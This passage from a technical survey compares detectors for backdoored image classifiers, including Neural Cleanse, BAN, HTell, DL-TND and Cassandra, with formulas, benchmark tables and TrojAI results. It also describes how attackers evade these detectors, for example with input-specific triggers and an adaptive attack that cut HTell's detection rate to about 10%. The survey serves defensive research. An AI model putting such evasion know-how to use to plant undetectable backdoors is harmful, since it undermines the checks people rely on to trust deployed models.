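|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small trigger | 20, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 76, 80, 84 | 71 | 6 | 5.7 |
| One large trigger | 55, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 76, 80, 84 | 71 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Four target classes | 18, 20, 22, 24, 70, 72, 74, 76, 80, 84 | 71 | 11 | 3.2 |
| Five target classes | 18, 20, 22, 24, 26, 72, 74, 76, 80, 84 | 49 | 27 | 0.8 |
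| No backdoor, one easy class | 50, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 76, 80, 84 | 71 | 6 | 2.4 |

With five target classes, the median is 49, halfway between the small masks and the large ones. Every mask is between 23 and 35 away from the median, and the MAD is 27. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 40. The smallest mask is 31 below the median, so its index is 31 / 40 = 0.8. The test misses all five backdoors, although their masks are obviously smaller than the rest.

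Wang and colleagues found both kinds of failure in real networks. On road signs, the test stopped working when the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. They attributed the difference to the number of classes, because uninfected classes need larger masks when there are many classes.

The outlier test could handle up to three target classes out of ten on MNIST and eight out of 43 on road signs. With more target classes it failed, but the searches still recovered the right triggers, so a person looking at the recovered patterns might notice the problem.

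If several triggers lead to the same class, one run finds only one of them. In a road-sign network with nine triggers, three rounds of detection and repair brought the success rate of all nine below 5%. A trigger that works only on images from one class is harder to find, because the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes, which multiplies the computation by about N for N classes. The team tried this search on one such backdoor in an MNIST network and found the trigger.

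### Triggers that are not patches

Neural Cleanse looks for a fixed pattern in a fixed place, but many newer triggers have neither. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 networks of three designs, with 60 networks for each type of trigger.

| Trigger | What it does to the image | Networks flagged, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | Replaces a 3-by-3 square | 56 |
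| Blend | Mixes in fixed random noise at 20% strength | 59 |
| Warp (WaNet) | Bends the image slightly | 34 |
| Colour reduction (Bpp) | Uses fewer colour levels, with dithering | 9 |
| Input-specific (IAD) | Adds a different pattern to each image | 0 |

It flagged none of 60 clean networks.

The result for blends is surprising because a mask of 0.2 over a 32-by-32 image has a size of 205, whereas *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) found that Neural Cleanse needed masks of only about 52 in clean CIFAR-10 networks. If the backdoor responded only to the complete noise pattern, its target class would need a larger mask than the other classes. Probably the networks also respond to a small part of the noise, and the search finds that part. If so, detection depends more on the size of the smallest pattern that works than on the size of the planted trigger.

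A warp has no fixed pattern, because the change at each pixel depends on the pixels around it. Neural Cleanse still flagged about half of the networks backdoored with warps, perhaps because they also responded to some small patch. If triggers are input-specific, there may be no universal trigger to find, because the attacker designs each image's trigger not to work on other images.

Attackers can also train backdoors that gradient-based trigger search recovers poorly, as Zhu, Tang and colleagues showed in *Gradient Shaping* (2024).

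### Natural backdoors in clean networks

The last row of the ten-class table shows the opposite error, a clean network with one class that happens to be easy to reach. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a patch that covers only 0.9% of the image but makes a clean VGG16 network from the official PyTorch collection assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class. A planted patch that the paper shows for comparison covers 4.6% of the image.

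The study counts a weakness as a natural backdoor if a fixed transformation sends most images of at least one class to a wrong class, while a person would still recognise the original. The transformation can be a patch, a warp, a colour filter or a function that computes a different pattern for each image. The researchers built a search for each of four types of image trigger and ran them on networks from public collections. Together with similar searches for language models, these found 315 natural backdoors in 56 models, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65.

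Recovering a working trigger therefore does not prove tampering. The trigger is still a security problem, because an attacker can use a natural backdoor just as well as a planted one.

Natural backdoors do not always cause false alarms. If all the classes are easy to reach, a clean network is not flagged, but a planted trigger is also harder to detect.

False alarms seem to depend on the dataset. In the *Universal Soldier* experiments, Neural Cleanse flagged none of 50 clean CIFAR-10 networks but three of 15 clean road-sign networks. If mask sizes for the 43 road-sign classes were independent and normally distributed, Neural Cleanse would flag six in ten clean networks. The observed rate of one in five is lower, but still high for a defender who plans to reject every flagged model.

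The 2022 study attributes natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and less to the network's design and the training procedure. If so, an honestly trained network should share many of the weaknesses of a suspect network trained on the same data. A defender who can train such a network could check whether the recovered trigger also works on it.

### Universal Soldier

Neural Cleanse starts from a random pattern. Xu and colleagues argue that it often stays too close to that starting point, and they show an example in which the mask changed but the pattern hardly did. The search can also settle on a real feature of the class. Universal Soldier starts instead from a universal perturbation of the suspect network, which may already contain part of the trigger. For each class t, it works in two steps:

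1. Take 300 clean images and compute a universal perturbation v with the algorithm from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but aim each DeepFool step at class t. Stop when v sends about 60% of the images there.
2. Split v into a mask and a pattern, and improve both for up to 500 steps by minimising ℓ(f(x′), t) − SSIM(x, x′) + |m|, where x′ is the stamped image.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how alike two images look, so subtracting it favours changes that leave the image looking similar. An unusually small result again marks the target class. In one backdoored network, the result's size was 4.5 for the target class and averaged 54 for the others.

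The main experiments used 240 networks, of which 65 were clean. Neither Universal Soldier nor Neural Cleanse flagged any of the clean ones. The table shows how many backdoored networks each method flagged, and its last row comes from an additional test.

| Backdoored networks | Neural Cleanse | Universal Soldier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patches | 93 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, patches | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
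| CIFAR-10, Latent Backdoor (a stronger patch attack) | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| CIFAR-10, input-specific triggers | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Road signs, small patches | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

The methods perform similarly on ordinary patches. The difference of five networks in the first row could be chance, and on ImageNet they did equally well. Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker result on road signs to a shortage of images, since 300 images spread over 43 classes leave about seven per class.

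Universal Soldier's clear gain is on input-specific triggers. Its masks for networks with these triggers had an average size of 0.13, less than one pixel, while the attacker's trigger could cover the whole image. Universal Soldier therefore probably identified the target class by finding some other small change that makes the network predict it, much as Neural Cleanse did with the Trojan Attack networks.

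On the ImageNet networks, Universal Soldier took about 267 seconds per class and Neural Cleanse 1,154. Part of the difference is that Neural Cleanse ran on the whole training set and Universal Soldier on 500 images. Xu and colleagues add that a defender can compute the universal perturbation once and reuse it on similar networks. But a perturbation computed on one network contains no information about a backdoor in another, so reusing it removes the main reason for starting the trigger search from a universal perturbation.

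### BAN: adversarial noise on neurons

BAN attacks the network's weights instead of its input, so the defender does not have to guess what form the trigger takes. The gradient is now the derivative of the loss with respect to changes in the neurons. The noise multiplies each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ:

output = σ( (1 + δ)·w·h + (1 + ξ)·b )

Here h is the output of the previous layer and σ is the neuron's activation function. A 30-step PGD attack chooses δ and ξ for all neurons to maximize the loss on clean images. On CIFAR-10 the limit is 0.3, so a weight of 2.0 can grow to 2.6. The clean images amount to 1% of the training set.

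Xu and colleagues expect this noise to make a clean network misclassify images into many different classes. In a backdoored network, some neurons form a shortcut to the target class. Activating them raises the loss on clean images from every other class, so the misclassifications should concentrate in the target class.

The noise alone gave inconsistent results from run to run, so BAN adds a second step. It looks for a mask m over the features that enter the network's final layer:

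minimise over m: loss using m·features − loss using (1 − m)·features + λ·|m|

The features that the mask keeps should be enough for correct answers, and the features it removes should lead to wrong ones. BAN then runs clean images through the noisy network using only the removed features. If the network assigns most of the images to one class, BAN flags the network and names that class as the target. A small four-layer network with a patch backdoor assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class, compared with 419 for a clean network of the same design.

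The CIFAR-10 tests covered 300 backdoored networks and 60 clean ones. BAN classified 350 of the 360 correctly, and Neural Cleanse 218. BAN flagged 59 of the 60 networks with warps, 59 with input-specific triggers, 58 with colour reduction, and none of the clean ones. On blends, it flagged 55, slightly fewer than the 59 that Neural Cleanse flagged.

BAN does not search each class separately, which saves the most time when there are many classes. It took 56 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network and 1,133 seconds on one trained on 200 ImageNet classes. BTI-DBF, an earlier detector that also separates features with a mask, took 77 and 5,793 seconds on the same networks.

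The result depends heavily on λ, the penalty on the feature mask. In one example, where the maximum possible mask size was 8,192, the mask's size was 7,898 with λ at 0.7, 597 at 0.8 and 22 at 0.9. Xu and colleagues used 0.75, which they chose by looking at the mask's size, without knowing whether the network had a backdoor. A defender with a new kind of network would have to find the right range again.

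BTI-DBF had no such penalty, and it flagged only five of 20 networks with patches and none of 20 with blends. Adding the penalty raised the counts to 18 and 20. Two other detectors designed for newer triggers, FeatureRE and Unicorn, also did worse than Neural Cleanse on patches overall. Xu and colleagues suggest that a simple patch affects the network's later features less than a warp does, so a method tuned to strong effects can miss it.

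### Detectors that need no search

Two papers from May 2026, by overlapping teams, present methods that don't search for a trigger. The methods examine only the final layer, which turns features into class scores. In a typical network, the score for class i is wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where wᵢ and bᵢ are the class's weights and bias and h is now the feature vector. To make triggered images reach the target class, training often enlarges that class's weights or bias, and this change can be detected without the trigger.

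*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes HTell, which feeds random feature vectors into the last part of a network and averages the probability of each class. If ten classes have equal scores, each has a probability of 10%. If a backdoor raises one class's score by 1, its probability rises to 23% and the others fall to 8.5% each. HTell flags the network if the highest average probability exceeds a threshold set for that type of network.

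*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which checks a network for backdoors without running it. DFBScanner computes up to 62 statistics from the final layer's weights and biases, such as their average and overall size for each class, and compares them with the average values for clean networks.

The HTell paper compares it with Neural Cleanse on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean networks, with many kinds of trigger.

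| Dataset | Neural Cleanse: detection / false alarms | Time | HTell: detection / false alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% / 0% | 231 s | 100% / 0% | 1.3 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 53% / 18% | 377 s | 98% / 4% | 8.5 ms |
| Road signs | 54% / 13% | 4,230 s | 99% / 1% | 13 ms |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 61% / 16% | over 24 hours | 99% / 0% | 15 ms |

The paper gives Neural Cleanse an overall detection rate of 47%, but the four rows average about 56% when weighted by the number of networks. To save time on the two larger datasets, the team ran the search only on the suspected target class, so those rows do not test the full comparison between classes. Neither problem comes close to explaining the gap between Neural Cleanse and DFBScanner, which detected 97.17% of the backdoors in a similar set of networks, with 0.95% false alarms. DFBScanner took about a millisecond per network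 on an ordinary processor.

On larger sets of networks, HTell had a false-alarm rate of 2.1% and DFBScanner 4.2%. If 1% of the models in a collection had backdoors, about two-thirds of HTell's alarms would be false. But both methods are fast enough to screen a whole collection, and a defender can then run a slower search on the models they flag. HTell and DFBScanner report only whether a model has a backdoor and, for most attacks, the target class. The slower search can also supply a candidate trigger, which the defender can test on images and use to repair the model.

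The new detectors need no images from the suspect model's owner, but someone has to train example networks to set the detection thresholds. HTell used 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks, and DFBScanner used 160 and 864. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that training these examples can be difficult for new network designs. Neural Cleanse needs only the suspect network and some clean images.

Attackers who know about these detectors can also evade them more easily than the main results suggest. HTell's detection rate fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on road signs against the most effective version of a backdoor trained specifically to avoid it. Feeding the random vectors in at an earlier layer brought the rates back to 92.1% and 89.3%, but the HTell paper reports no tests against attackers who had prepared for that change too.

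## Comparing Carlini–Wagner perturbations across images

Neural Cleanse tests a class by the size of its mask, which can mislead when a trigger is large or when a clean network has a class that is easy to reach. In 2020, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (not the Neural Cleanse team) proposed a data-limited detector, DL-TND, which attacks each clean image in two ways and measures how similarly the network's neurons respond. If a class is a backdoor's target, both attacks should reach it through the same shortcut and produce similar responses. The detector needs the network's weights and at least one clean image per class.

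### Two attacks for each class

For each class k, the detector computes one universal perturbation and a separate perturbation for every image that the network places outside k. Each consists of a mask m and a pattern δ, as in the stamping formula. The universal perturbation solves

minimise over m and δ: A + B + λ·|m|

A = sum over images outside k of max( Z_y − max{Zᵢ : i ≠ y}, −τ )

B = sum over images in k of max( max{Zᵢ : i ≠ k} − Z_k, −τ )

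The Z values are the logits for the stamped image, y is the label the network gave the clean image, and τ sets the margin, like κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack. Minimising A changes the labels of images outside k, and minimising B keeps the labels of images in k the same. As in Neural Cleanse, λ sets how heavily each pixel is penalised.

The perturbation for a single image outside k minimises C + λ·|m|, where

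C = max( max{Zᵢ : i ≠ k} − Z_k, −τ )

C has the same form as the terms of B, but this image starts outside k, so the attack has to move it there.

The universal attack does not require images outside k to end up in k, but the trigger is a good solution when k is the target class, because it changes the label of every image outside k and preserves the labels of images in k. The trigger is a worse solution for any other class j, because it does not change the labels of images already in the target class, which raises A, and it changes the labels of images in j, which raises B.

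To solve these problems, Wang and colleagues let the mask take any value between 0 and 1 and use proximal gradient descent. Each round takes an ordinary gradient step on the attack loss F (A + B or C), then applies the pixel penalty and the limits exactly:

a = m − μ·∂F/∂m

m ← clip( sign(a)·max(|a| − λμ, 0), 0, 1 )

δ ← clip( δ − μ·∂F/∂δ, 0, 255 )

Here μ is the step size. Because a mask value cannot be negative, the second line amounts to subtracting λμ from a and replacing any negative result with 0. With μ = 0.1 and λ = 1, this line subtracts 0.1 each round. If a pixel has a mask value of 0.3 and a derivative of −2, its mask value rises to 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4. If the derivative is −0.5, the mask value falls to 0.25, and it reaches 0 after five more rounds if the derivative stays the same.

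The detector then stamps each image with the universal perturbation and, separately, with its own perturbation. It records the outputs of the network's penultimate layer, r, and computes their cosine similarity:

v = r₁·r₂ / (‖r₁‖ ‖r₂‖)

Suppose the layer has three neurons and the third responds to the trigger. If the two attacks produce outputs of (1, 0, 8) and (0, 1, 4), the similarity is 32 / (8.06 × 4.12) = 0.96, although the second output is about half as strong. If they produce (6, 1, 0) and (1, 5, 2), the similarity is 0.33.

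Each class has one score per image. The detector takes the median of each class's scores, or sometimes a quartile, and if that value reaches a chosen threshold, it flags the network as backdoored and the class as the target. In one backdoored network that Wang and colleagues plotted, the target class's scores clustered near 1, while the other classes' scores were spread around 0.

### Why agreement differs from size

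A small universal mask shows that a class is easy to reach from many images, whereas agreement shows that the attack changes a single image in the same way as it changes all of them together. A clean network with one easy class can have a small universal mask but low agreement, because the smallest perturbation that reaches that class may be different for a ship and a deer. Measuring agreement also doesn't require the other classes to be normal. In the earlier example with five target classes out of ten, the outlier test missed all five, but a fixed threshold on similarity could flag each one.

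Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, give a mathematical argument for a related signal. They find the smallest perturbation that changes one image's label and test whether it also works on another image from the same class. For two random images, let P_both be the probability that each image's perturbation works on the other, and P_neither the probability that neither does. If only one of the two works, it is equally likely to be either, so the probability that the first image's perturbation works on the second is

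P_both + (1 − P_both − P_neither)/2 = 1/2 + (P_both − P_neither)/2

This value exceeds 1/2 exactly when P_both is larger than P_neither. For example, if P_both is 0.1 and P_neither is 0.7, the value is 0.2. In a clean network, changing two images with one perturbation usually takes a larger perturbation than changing either image alone, so the smallest perturbation for one image rarely works on the other. In a backdoored network, the trigger can be close to the smallest perturbation for both images, which pushes the value above 1/2.

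The threshold of 1/2 comes from the argument, so a defender does not need clean networks to set it. In two-class networks, where comparing mask sizes across classes is useless, Xiang and colleagues found all the target classes in 239 of 250 backdoored networks. They matched the search to the type of trigger, which a defender would not know. On 145 clean networks, the search for added patterns raised no false alarms and the search for patches raised 14.

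Xiang and colleagues also tested the cosine similarity from DL-TND. It generally separated target classes from other classes when the networks shared a dataset and an architecture, but the right threshold varied with both. A defender who uses one threshold for every network could miss backdoors in some and raise false alarms in others.

Agreement also depends partly on size. The attack on a single image looks for a small mask, so it uses the trigger only if the trigger, or some part of it, is smaller than the change that would otherwise move the image into the class. Suppose the trigger covers 16 pixels, most images can be moved into the class by changing 10 pixels that differ from image to image, and a universal mask for a clean class needs 70. The universal attack would find the trigger but most of the single-image attacks would not, so the similarity could be low. Neural Cleanse would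 still probably flag the class, because it would compare 16 with 70.

### The test on 170 networks

Wang and colleagues trained 85 backdoored and 85 clean networks, using ResNet-50, VGG16 and AlexNet architectures and data from CIFAR-10, road signs and a nine-class version of ImageNet. The triggers were a dot, a cross or a triangle on CIFAR-10 and road signs, and watermarks on ImageNet. Some networks had two target classes, one for the dot and one for the cross. The detector used five clean images per class for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and two for road signs.

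The table shows how many clean and backdoored networks each method classified correctly. The similarity test appears twice, once with a fixed threshold of 0.7 and once with the outlier test that Neural Cleanse uses.

| Dataset | Networks (clean / backdoored) | Similarity, threshold 0.7 | Similarity, outlier test | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 / 40 | 40 / 39 | 32 / 33 | 22 / 26 |
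| Road signs | 30 / 30 | 30 / 29 | 23 / 30 | 21 / 18 |
| ImageNet, nine classes | 15 / 15 | 14 / 14 | 12 / 11 | 11 / 4 |
| Total | 85 / 85 | 84 / 82 | 67 / 74 | 54 / 48 |

The fixed threshold of 0.7 gave excellent results, but Wang and colleagues do not mention choosing it on a separate set of networks. They report that any threshold from 0.54 to 0.896 would detect more than 76.5% of the backdoored networks and pass more than 82% of the clean ones. At the ends of that range, the detector could miss up to 19 backdoored networks or flag up to 15 clean ones. A defender without example networks would have to guess a threshold or use the outlier test, which flagged 18 of the 85 clean networks.

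The outlier test is also the fairer comparison with Neural Cleanse, and the similarity scores still did better. But Neural Cleanse performed unusually badly here, flagging 18 of 40 clean CIFAR-10 networks and missing 14 of 40 backdoored ones. It made far fewer errors of both kinds in the BAN experiments with patch triggers. Wang and colleagues do not report how many images they gave Neural Cleanse. If it had only a few per class, that could explain part of the gap.

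The similarity test needs few images. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.96 with one image per class, 0.98 with two and 1 with five. It also worked when backdoors were rare, with an AUC of 0.99 when five of 55 networks were backdoored.

Weaker backdoors were harder to detect. The main test used poisoning rates of 10–12%, which gave attack success rates of at least 98.6%. Wang and colleagues then lowered the poisoning rate to 1%, 0.7% and 0.5%. Average attack success fell from 99% to 82%, 65% and 30%, and the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.95, 0.91 and 0.82. This is likely because a weak trigger is a shortcut for only some images. If the two attacks agree on fewer than half of the images, the median score stays low. An attacker might accept a 30% success rate, especially if they can try more than once.

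Triggers differed between networks in shape, colour and position, but each one was a fixed pattern. The main test had no warps or image-specific triggers. A universal perturbation might still expose some triggers of these kinds. *DeBackdoor* (2025) reports that networks trained with image-specific triggers also learned fixed triggers that worked on any image.

### A detector that starts from random noise

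The companion data-free detector, DF-TND, does not need images from the network's classes. It starts from any image, even random noise, and changes it to make neurons in the penultimate layer as active as possible:

maximise over m, δ and w: Σ wᵢ·rᵢ(x̂) − λ·|m|, with every wᵢ at least 0 and a total of 1

Here x̂ is the stamped image and rᵢ is the output of neuron i. For a given image, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the most active neuron. Optimising w can therefore select a neuron, so the defender does not have to choose one.

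The detector repeats this from many starting images and averages the increase in each class's logit. If one class's average increase exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the network and identifies that class as the target. In one backdoored network, the target class's logit rose by at least 600 for each of ten images, whereas the largest increase for any class in a clean network was 10. With thresholds from 55 to 400, the detector flagged more than 85% of backdoored networks and fewer than 10% of clean ones.

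*MM-BD* (2022) offers an explanation for why a search from noise might find a backdoor. Suppose a linear classifier gives every training image its assigned label by a margin of at least τ. Before the attacker adds the trigger v to an image of class s, the logit for s is at least τ higher than the logit for the target t. Afterwards, the logit for t is at least τ higher, so the trigger must have changed the difference by at least 2τ, twice the minimum margin required for a clean image. The argument compares minimum values in a linear model, so it does not guarantee that the target class will stand out in a deep network.

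Wang and colleagues tested the data-free detector on ten backdoored and ten clean networks, using 1,000 starting images. The AUC was at least 0.99 on both CIFAR-10 and the nine-class ImageNet, whether the detector started from clean images or from noise. The recovered patterns often resembled the trigger in shape, though their colour or position sometimes differed. In clean networks, the patterns looked like noise. The detector was less reliable than DL-TND on the weakest backdoors, with an AUC of 0.70 when attack success was 30%.

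A further test used clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. For example, the attacker alters photographs of deer so that the network's internal representation of them resembles that of planes. The network then learns to confuse certain images of the two classes. The data-free detector had an AUC of 0.92 on 20 poisoned and 20 clean networks. The version tested works without a trigger when the network is running, so the result is little evidence of whether the detector can find hidden triggers planted with correct labels.

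*MM-BD* describes a detector that also starts from noise but runs a separate search for each class. For each one, it maximises the gap between that class's logit and the highest other logit, then tests whether one class's largest gap is an outlier. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 87% of clean networks as clean. For each of ten kinds of backdoor, it detected between 77% and 100% of the backdoored networks. The search took 27 seconds per network.

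### Results from other teams

Later tests of both detectors gave much weaker results. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) ran the original code for the data-limited detector on networks with polygon-shaped triggers or no backdoor, taken from the first four rounds of TrojAI, the US government programme. In the first round, the detector's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.73 for Neural Cleanse. In the next three, which included triggers that work only on certain classes, the detector's AUC was 0.62, 0.61 and 0.64. The paper attributes many false alarms to natural backdoors. If a clean network has one, both of the detector's attacks may use it, and their agreement would look like evidence of a planted backdoor.

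*MM-BD* found that the detector performed poorly even on simple patches, with five images per class on CIFAR-10 and the threshold that suited it best. The detector wrongly flagged half of 30 clean networks. It detected 33% of networks with one kind of patch and 3% of those with a single-colour patch. A detection counted only if it identified the right target class. Both triggers worked on at least 98% of images on average, so weak attacks cannot explain the missed detections. *MM-BD* attributes them to the detector's assumptions about a trigger's shape or colour, but this does not explain why it flagged half the clean networks. The threshold's dependence on architecture may have contributed, since these networks were ResNet-18s, which Wang and colleagues had not tested.

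*Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021) reports a third test, with AUCs of 0.45 and 0.51 on two architectures from TrojAI's first round, no better than guessing. The paper describes the method as data-limited but abbreviates it as "DFTND", so it is unclear which of the two detectors the researchers ran.

In *FreeEagle*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report the most detailed independent test of the data-free detector. They set each threshold on 30% of the networks, allowing at most 5% false alarms, and tested the detector on the rest. The table shows the share of backdoored networks the detector identified when the trigger worked on every class.

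| Network and dataset | Patch | Blend | Photo or colour filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet subset | 76% | 32% | 90% |
| GoogLeNet, road signs | 23% | 8% | 31% |
| Seven-layer network, MNIST | 5% | 23% | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all the attacks that Fu and colleagues tested, the detector found 11% of backdoored networks, compared with 28% for Neural Cleanse. They suggest that the search recovers better images from deeper networks. This may partly explain why their results differ from the original ones, because Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with ResNet-50s. The settings may also matter, since the code that Wang and colleagues released lets users change both the sparsity penalty and the decision threshold. *DeBackdoor* reports the same low figures for this detector, but it took most of its comparison data from Fu and colleagues, so it is not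 a separate test.

Some failures follow from the assumption that one trigger moves images from every class to the same target. When the trigger worked only on chosen source classes, the data-free detector's success on ResNet-50 patches fell from 76% to 18%. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) reports that the detector also failed on a backdoor with no single target class.

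Other comparisons between perturbations can help detect such backdoors. The K-Arm paper compares the smallest trigger that makes the model classify class s as class t with the smallest one that does the reverse. Two classes that naturally look alike should be easy to confuse in both directions, whereas a backdoor makes only one direction easy. Adding this comparison raised the K-Arm detector's AUC in the later TrojAI rounds from 0.76–0.80 to 0.89–0.91. *UMD* (2023) measures whether a trigger found for one pair of source and target classes also works for another pair. The method therefore still applies when each source class has its own target, as long as the attacker uses the same trigger for all of them.

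## Cassandra: classifying models by their universal perturbations

DL-TND reduces each pair of perturbations to one similarity score and compares it with a threshold the defender must choose. A defender with many example models can instead train a second network to recognise the perturbations of a backdoored model. *Cassandra* (Zhang, Mian and colleagues, 2020) does this with universal perturbations, which it treats as a fingerprint of the suspect network.

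Cassandra is based on the expectation that a backdoor moves a network's decision boundaries, which determine what a universal perturbation looks like. A backdoor should also make the network more sensitive to small local patterns, so the strongest part of the perturbation might reflect the trigger. A smaller overall perturbation should be enough to change a backdoored network's predictions.

### From a perturbation to a probability

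Cassandra checks a suspect network in five steps:

1. Divide the clean images into ten batches. For each batch, compute two universal perturbations with DeepFool steps, one limited in L∞ and one in L2. Stop when the perturbation changes the network's answer on 80% of the images, or after a set number of rounds.
2. Slide a 50-by-50 window over a greyscale copy of each perturbation and keep the position with the most energy, meaning the largest sum of absolute values. A small network turns this window into 256 numbers.
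3. Feed the whole perturbation to MobileNetV3, an image network already trained on ImageNet, which turns it into 1,280 numbers.
4. Add the attack difficulty, γ. This makes 1,537 numbers for each norm and 3,074 for the two together.
5. Convert these numbers into a probability that the suspect network has a backdoor, and average the probabilities from the ten batches.

Attack difficulty is the energy of the perturbation divided by its success rate:

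γ = E / S

E is the perturbation's energy, measured as its L1 norm, and S is the share of images whose label it changes. If a perturbation with an energy of 400 changes the labels one network gives to 80% of images, γ is 500. If a perturbation with an energy of 300 changes only 50% of another network's labels, γ is 600, so by this measure the second network is harder to attack, although its perturbation is smaller.

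Cassandra's attack is untargeted, so it avoids the separate search for each class that makes Neural Cleanse slow. Checking one network took about 560 seconds. The perturbation may not lead to the backdoor's target class, as Abad and colleagues later found with untargeted attacks on single images. But the classifier can use any consistent difference between clean and backdoored networks, whether or not the attack exploits the backdoor.

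### Finding the target class

To identify the target class, Cassandra runs FGSM towards each class in turn. S is now the share of images that the network assigns to that class, so the backdoor's target should have an unusually low γ. The table gives invented numbers for a network with five classes, in which class 0 is the target.

| Class | Energy E | Success rate S | γ = E / S |
|---|---|---|---|
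| 0 | 90 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 1 | 88 | 0.40 | 220 |
| 2 | 92 | 0.40 | 230 |
| 3 | 84 | 0.35 | 240 |
| 4 | 95 | 0.38 | 250 |

The median γ is 230 and the MAD is 10, so class 0 has an anomaly index of 130 / 14.8 = 8.8, far above the threshold of 2. Its energy equals the median, so an outlier test on energy would miss it. Zhang and colleagues show a real network in which γ identified the target class but energy did not. This is probably because FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, so apart from clipping, the energy is the same for every class and only the success rate can differ.

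The outlier test is unreliable with so few classes. If class 0 had a γ of 180 instead of 100, its index would still be 3.4, and that difference might be ordinary variation in a clean network. Cassandra therefore runs the test only on networks that the classifier has flagged. This raised the accuracy of target-class prediction from 76.1% to 90.0% on MNIST networks, and from 70.0% to 88.1% on a collection of 1,000 road-sign networks. When Zhang and colleagues used the true clean and backdoored labels instead of the classifier's, accuracy rose to 95.0% and 91.7%. They do not state whether these figures include clean networks. If they do, much of the improvement probably comes from no longer naming a target class for clean networks.

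### The TrojAI benchmark

The road-sign networks came from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests, which *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes. In each detection round, NIST published networks labelled clean or backdoored, which teams used to develop their detectors. It kept a test set hidden, and usually also a holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. NIST ran the teams' software on its own machines, without an internet connection, so nobody could inspect the hidden networks by hand.

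The first networks classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and the usual trigger was a coloured polygon.

| Round | Public networks | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | Five classes, with one target for all of them |
| 1 (June 2020) | 1,000 | Same design as round 0 |
| 2 (August 2020) | 1,104 | 5 to 25 classes, and some triggers that work on only one or two of them |
| 3 (December 2020) | 1,008 | Like round 2, but with adversarial training |
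| 4 (February 2021) | 1,007 | Up to two triggers per network |

The programme also used colour filters that cover the whole image, and triggers that work only in a particular place or colour. Whenever possible, NIST trained each network from scratch, because backdoored copies of a public network are easy to recognise by comparing their weights with the original's. It also tried to make the networks resist adversarial examples, so that detectors would have to find the backdoor rather than ordinary vulnerability to those examples.

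TrojAI later moved on to language, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detection. It produced 19,264 networks in total, about half of them backdoored. Researchers outside the programme also use these networks. For example, they were used to test TRODO, a later detector that attacks images from outside the training data.

### Accuracy and the ablation

Zhang and colleagues tested Cassandra on rounds 0 and 1 and on small MNIST networks that they trained themselves, with two types of trigger.

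| Networks | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.4% | 76.6% |
| TrojAI round 0 | 92.5% | 67.5% |
| TrojAI round 1 | 92.0% | 74.0% |

In June 2020, Cassandra had the highest AUC on the leaderboard for NIST's hidden round 0 test set, at 0.983. The next team had 0.958.

The comparison with Neural Cleanse gives Cassandra an advantage, because Cassandra learned from labelled examples while Neural Cleanse used a fixed outlier test. Zhang and colleagues say the difficulty of finding a good threshold is one reason for the gap in performance. Training a classifier on the mask sizes from Neural Cleanse would have shown how much of the gap comes from the universal perturbations and how much from the labelled examples.

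The team's ablation, which removed parts of the method, gives some idea of what the classifier uses. All accuracies are for round 0.

| Perturbations given to the classifier | Without γ | With γ |
|---|---|---|
| One L∞ perturbation from all the images | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Ten L∞ perturbations, one per batch | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Ten L∞ and ten L2 perturbations | 85.0% | 92.5% |

Half the networks have backdoors, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Using a single perturbation raises this to 77.5%, so its appearance carries information about the backdoor. Using ten adds 7.5 percentage points. Averaging removes some of the variation between batches, but the classifier also gets ten times as many training examples, which could help because it has 5.5 million parameters and only 160 networks to learn from.

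Attack difficulty adds another 5 to 7.5 points, although it is only one number per perturbation. In principle, the classifier could calculate the energy from the perturbation it already has, but not the success rate, which depends on how the suspect network responds. The success rate may therefore be the most useful new information in γ. The team did not test γ alone, so it is unclear how much the other 3,072 numbers add to it.

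The smaller differences are weak evidence. Round 0 has 200 networks, so a difference of 2.5 percentage points is five networks. The L2 perturbations made no difference without γ, and their apparent benefit with γ could be chance.

### Training and test models from the same source

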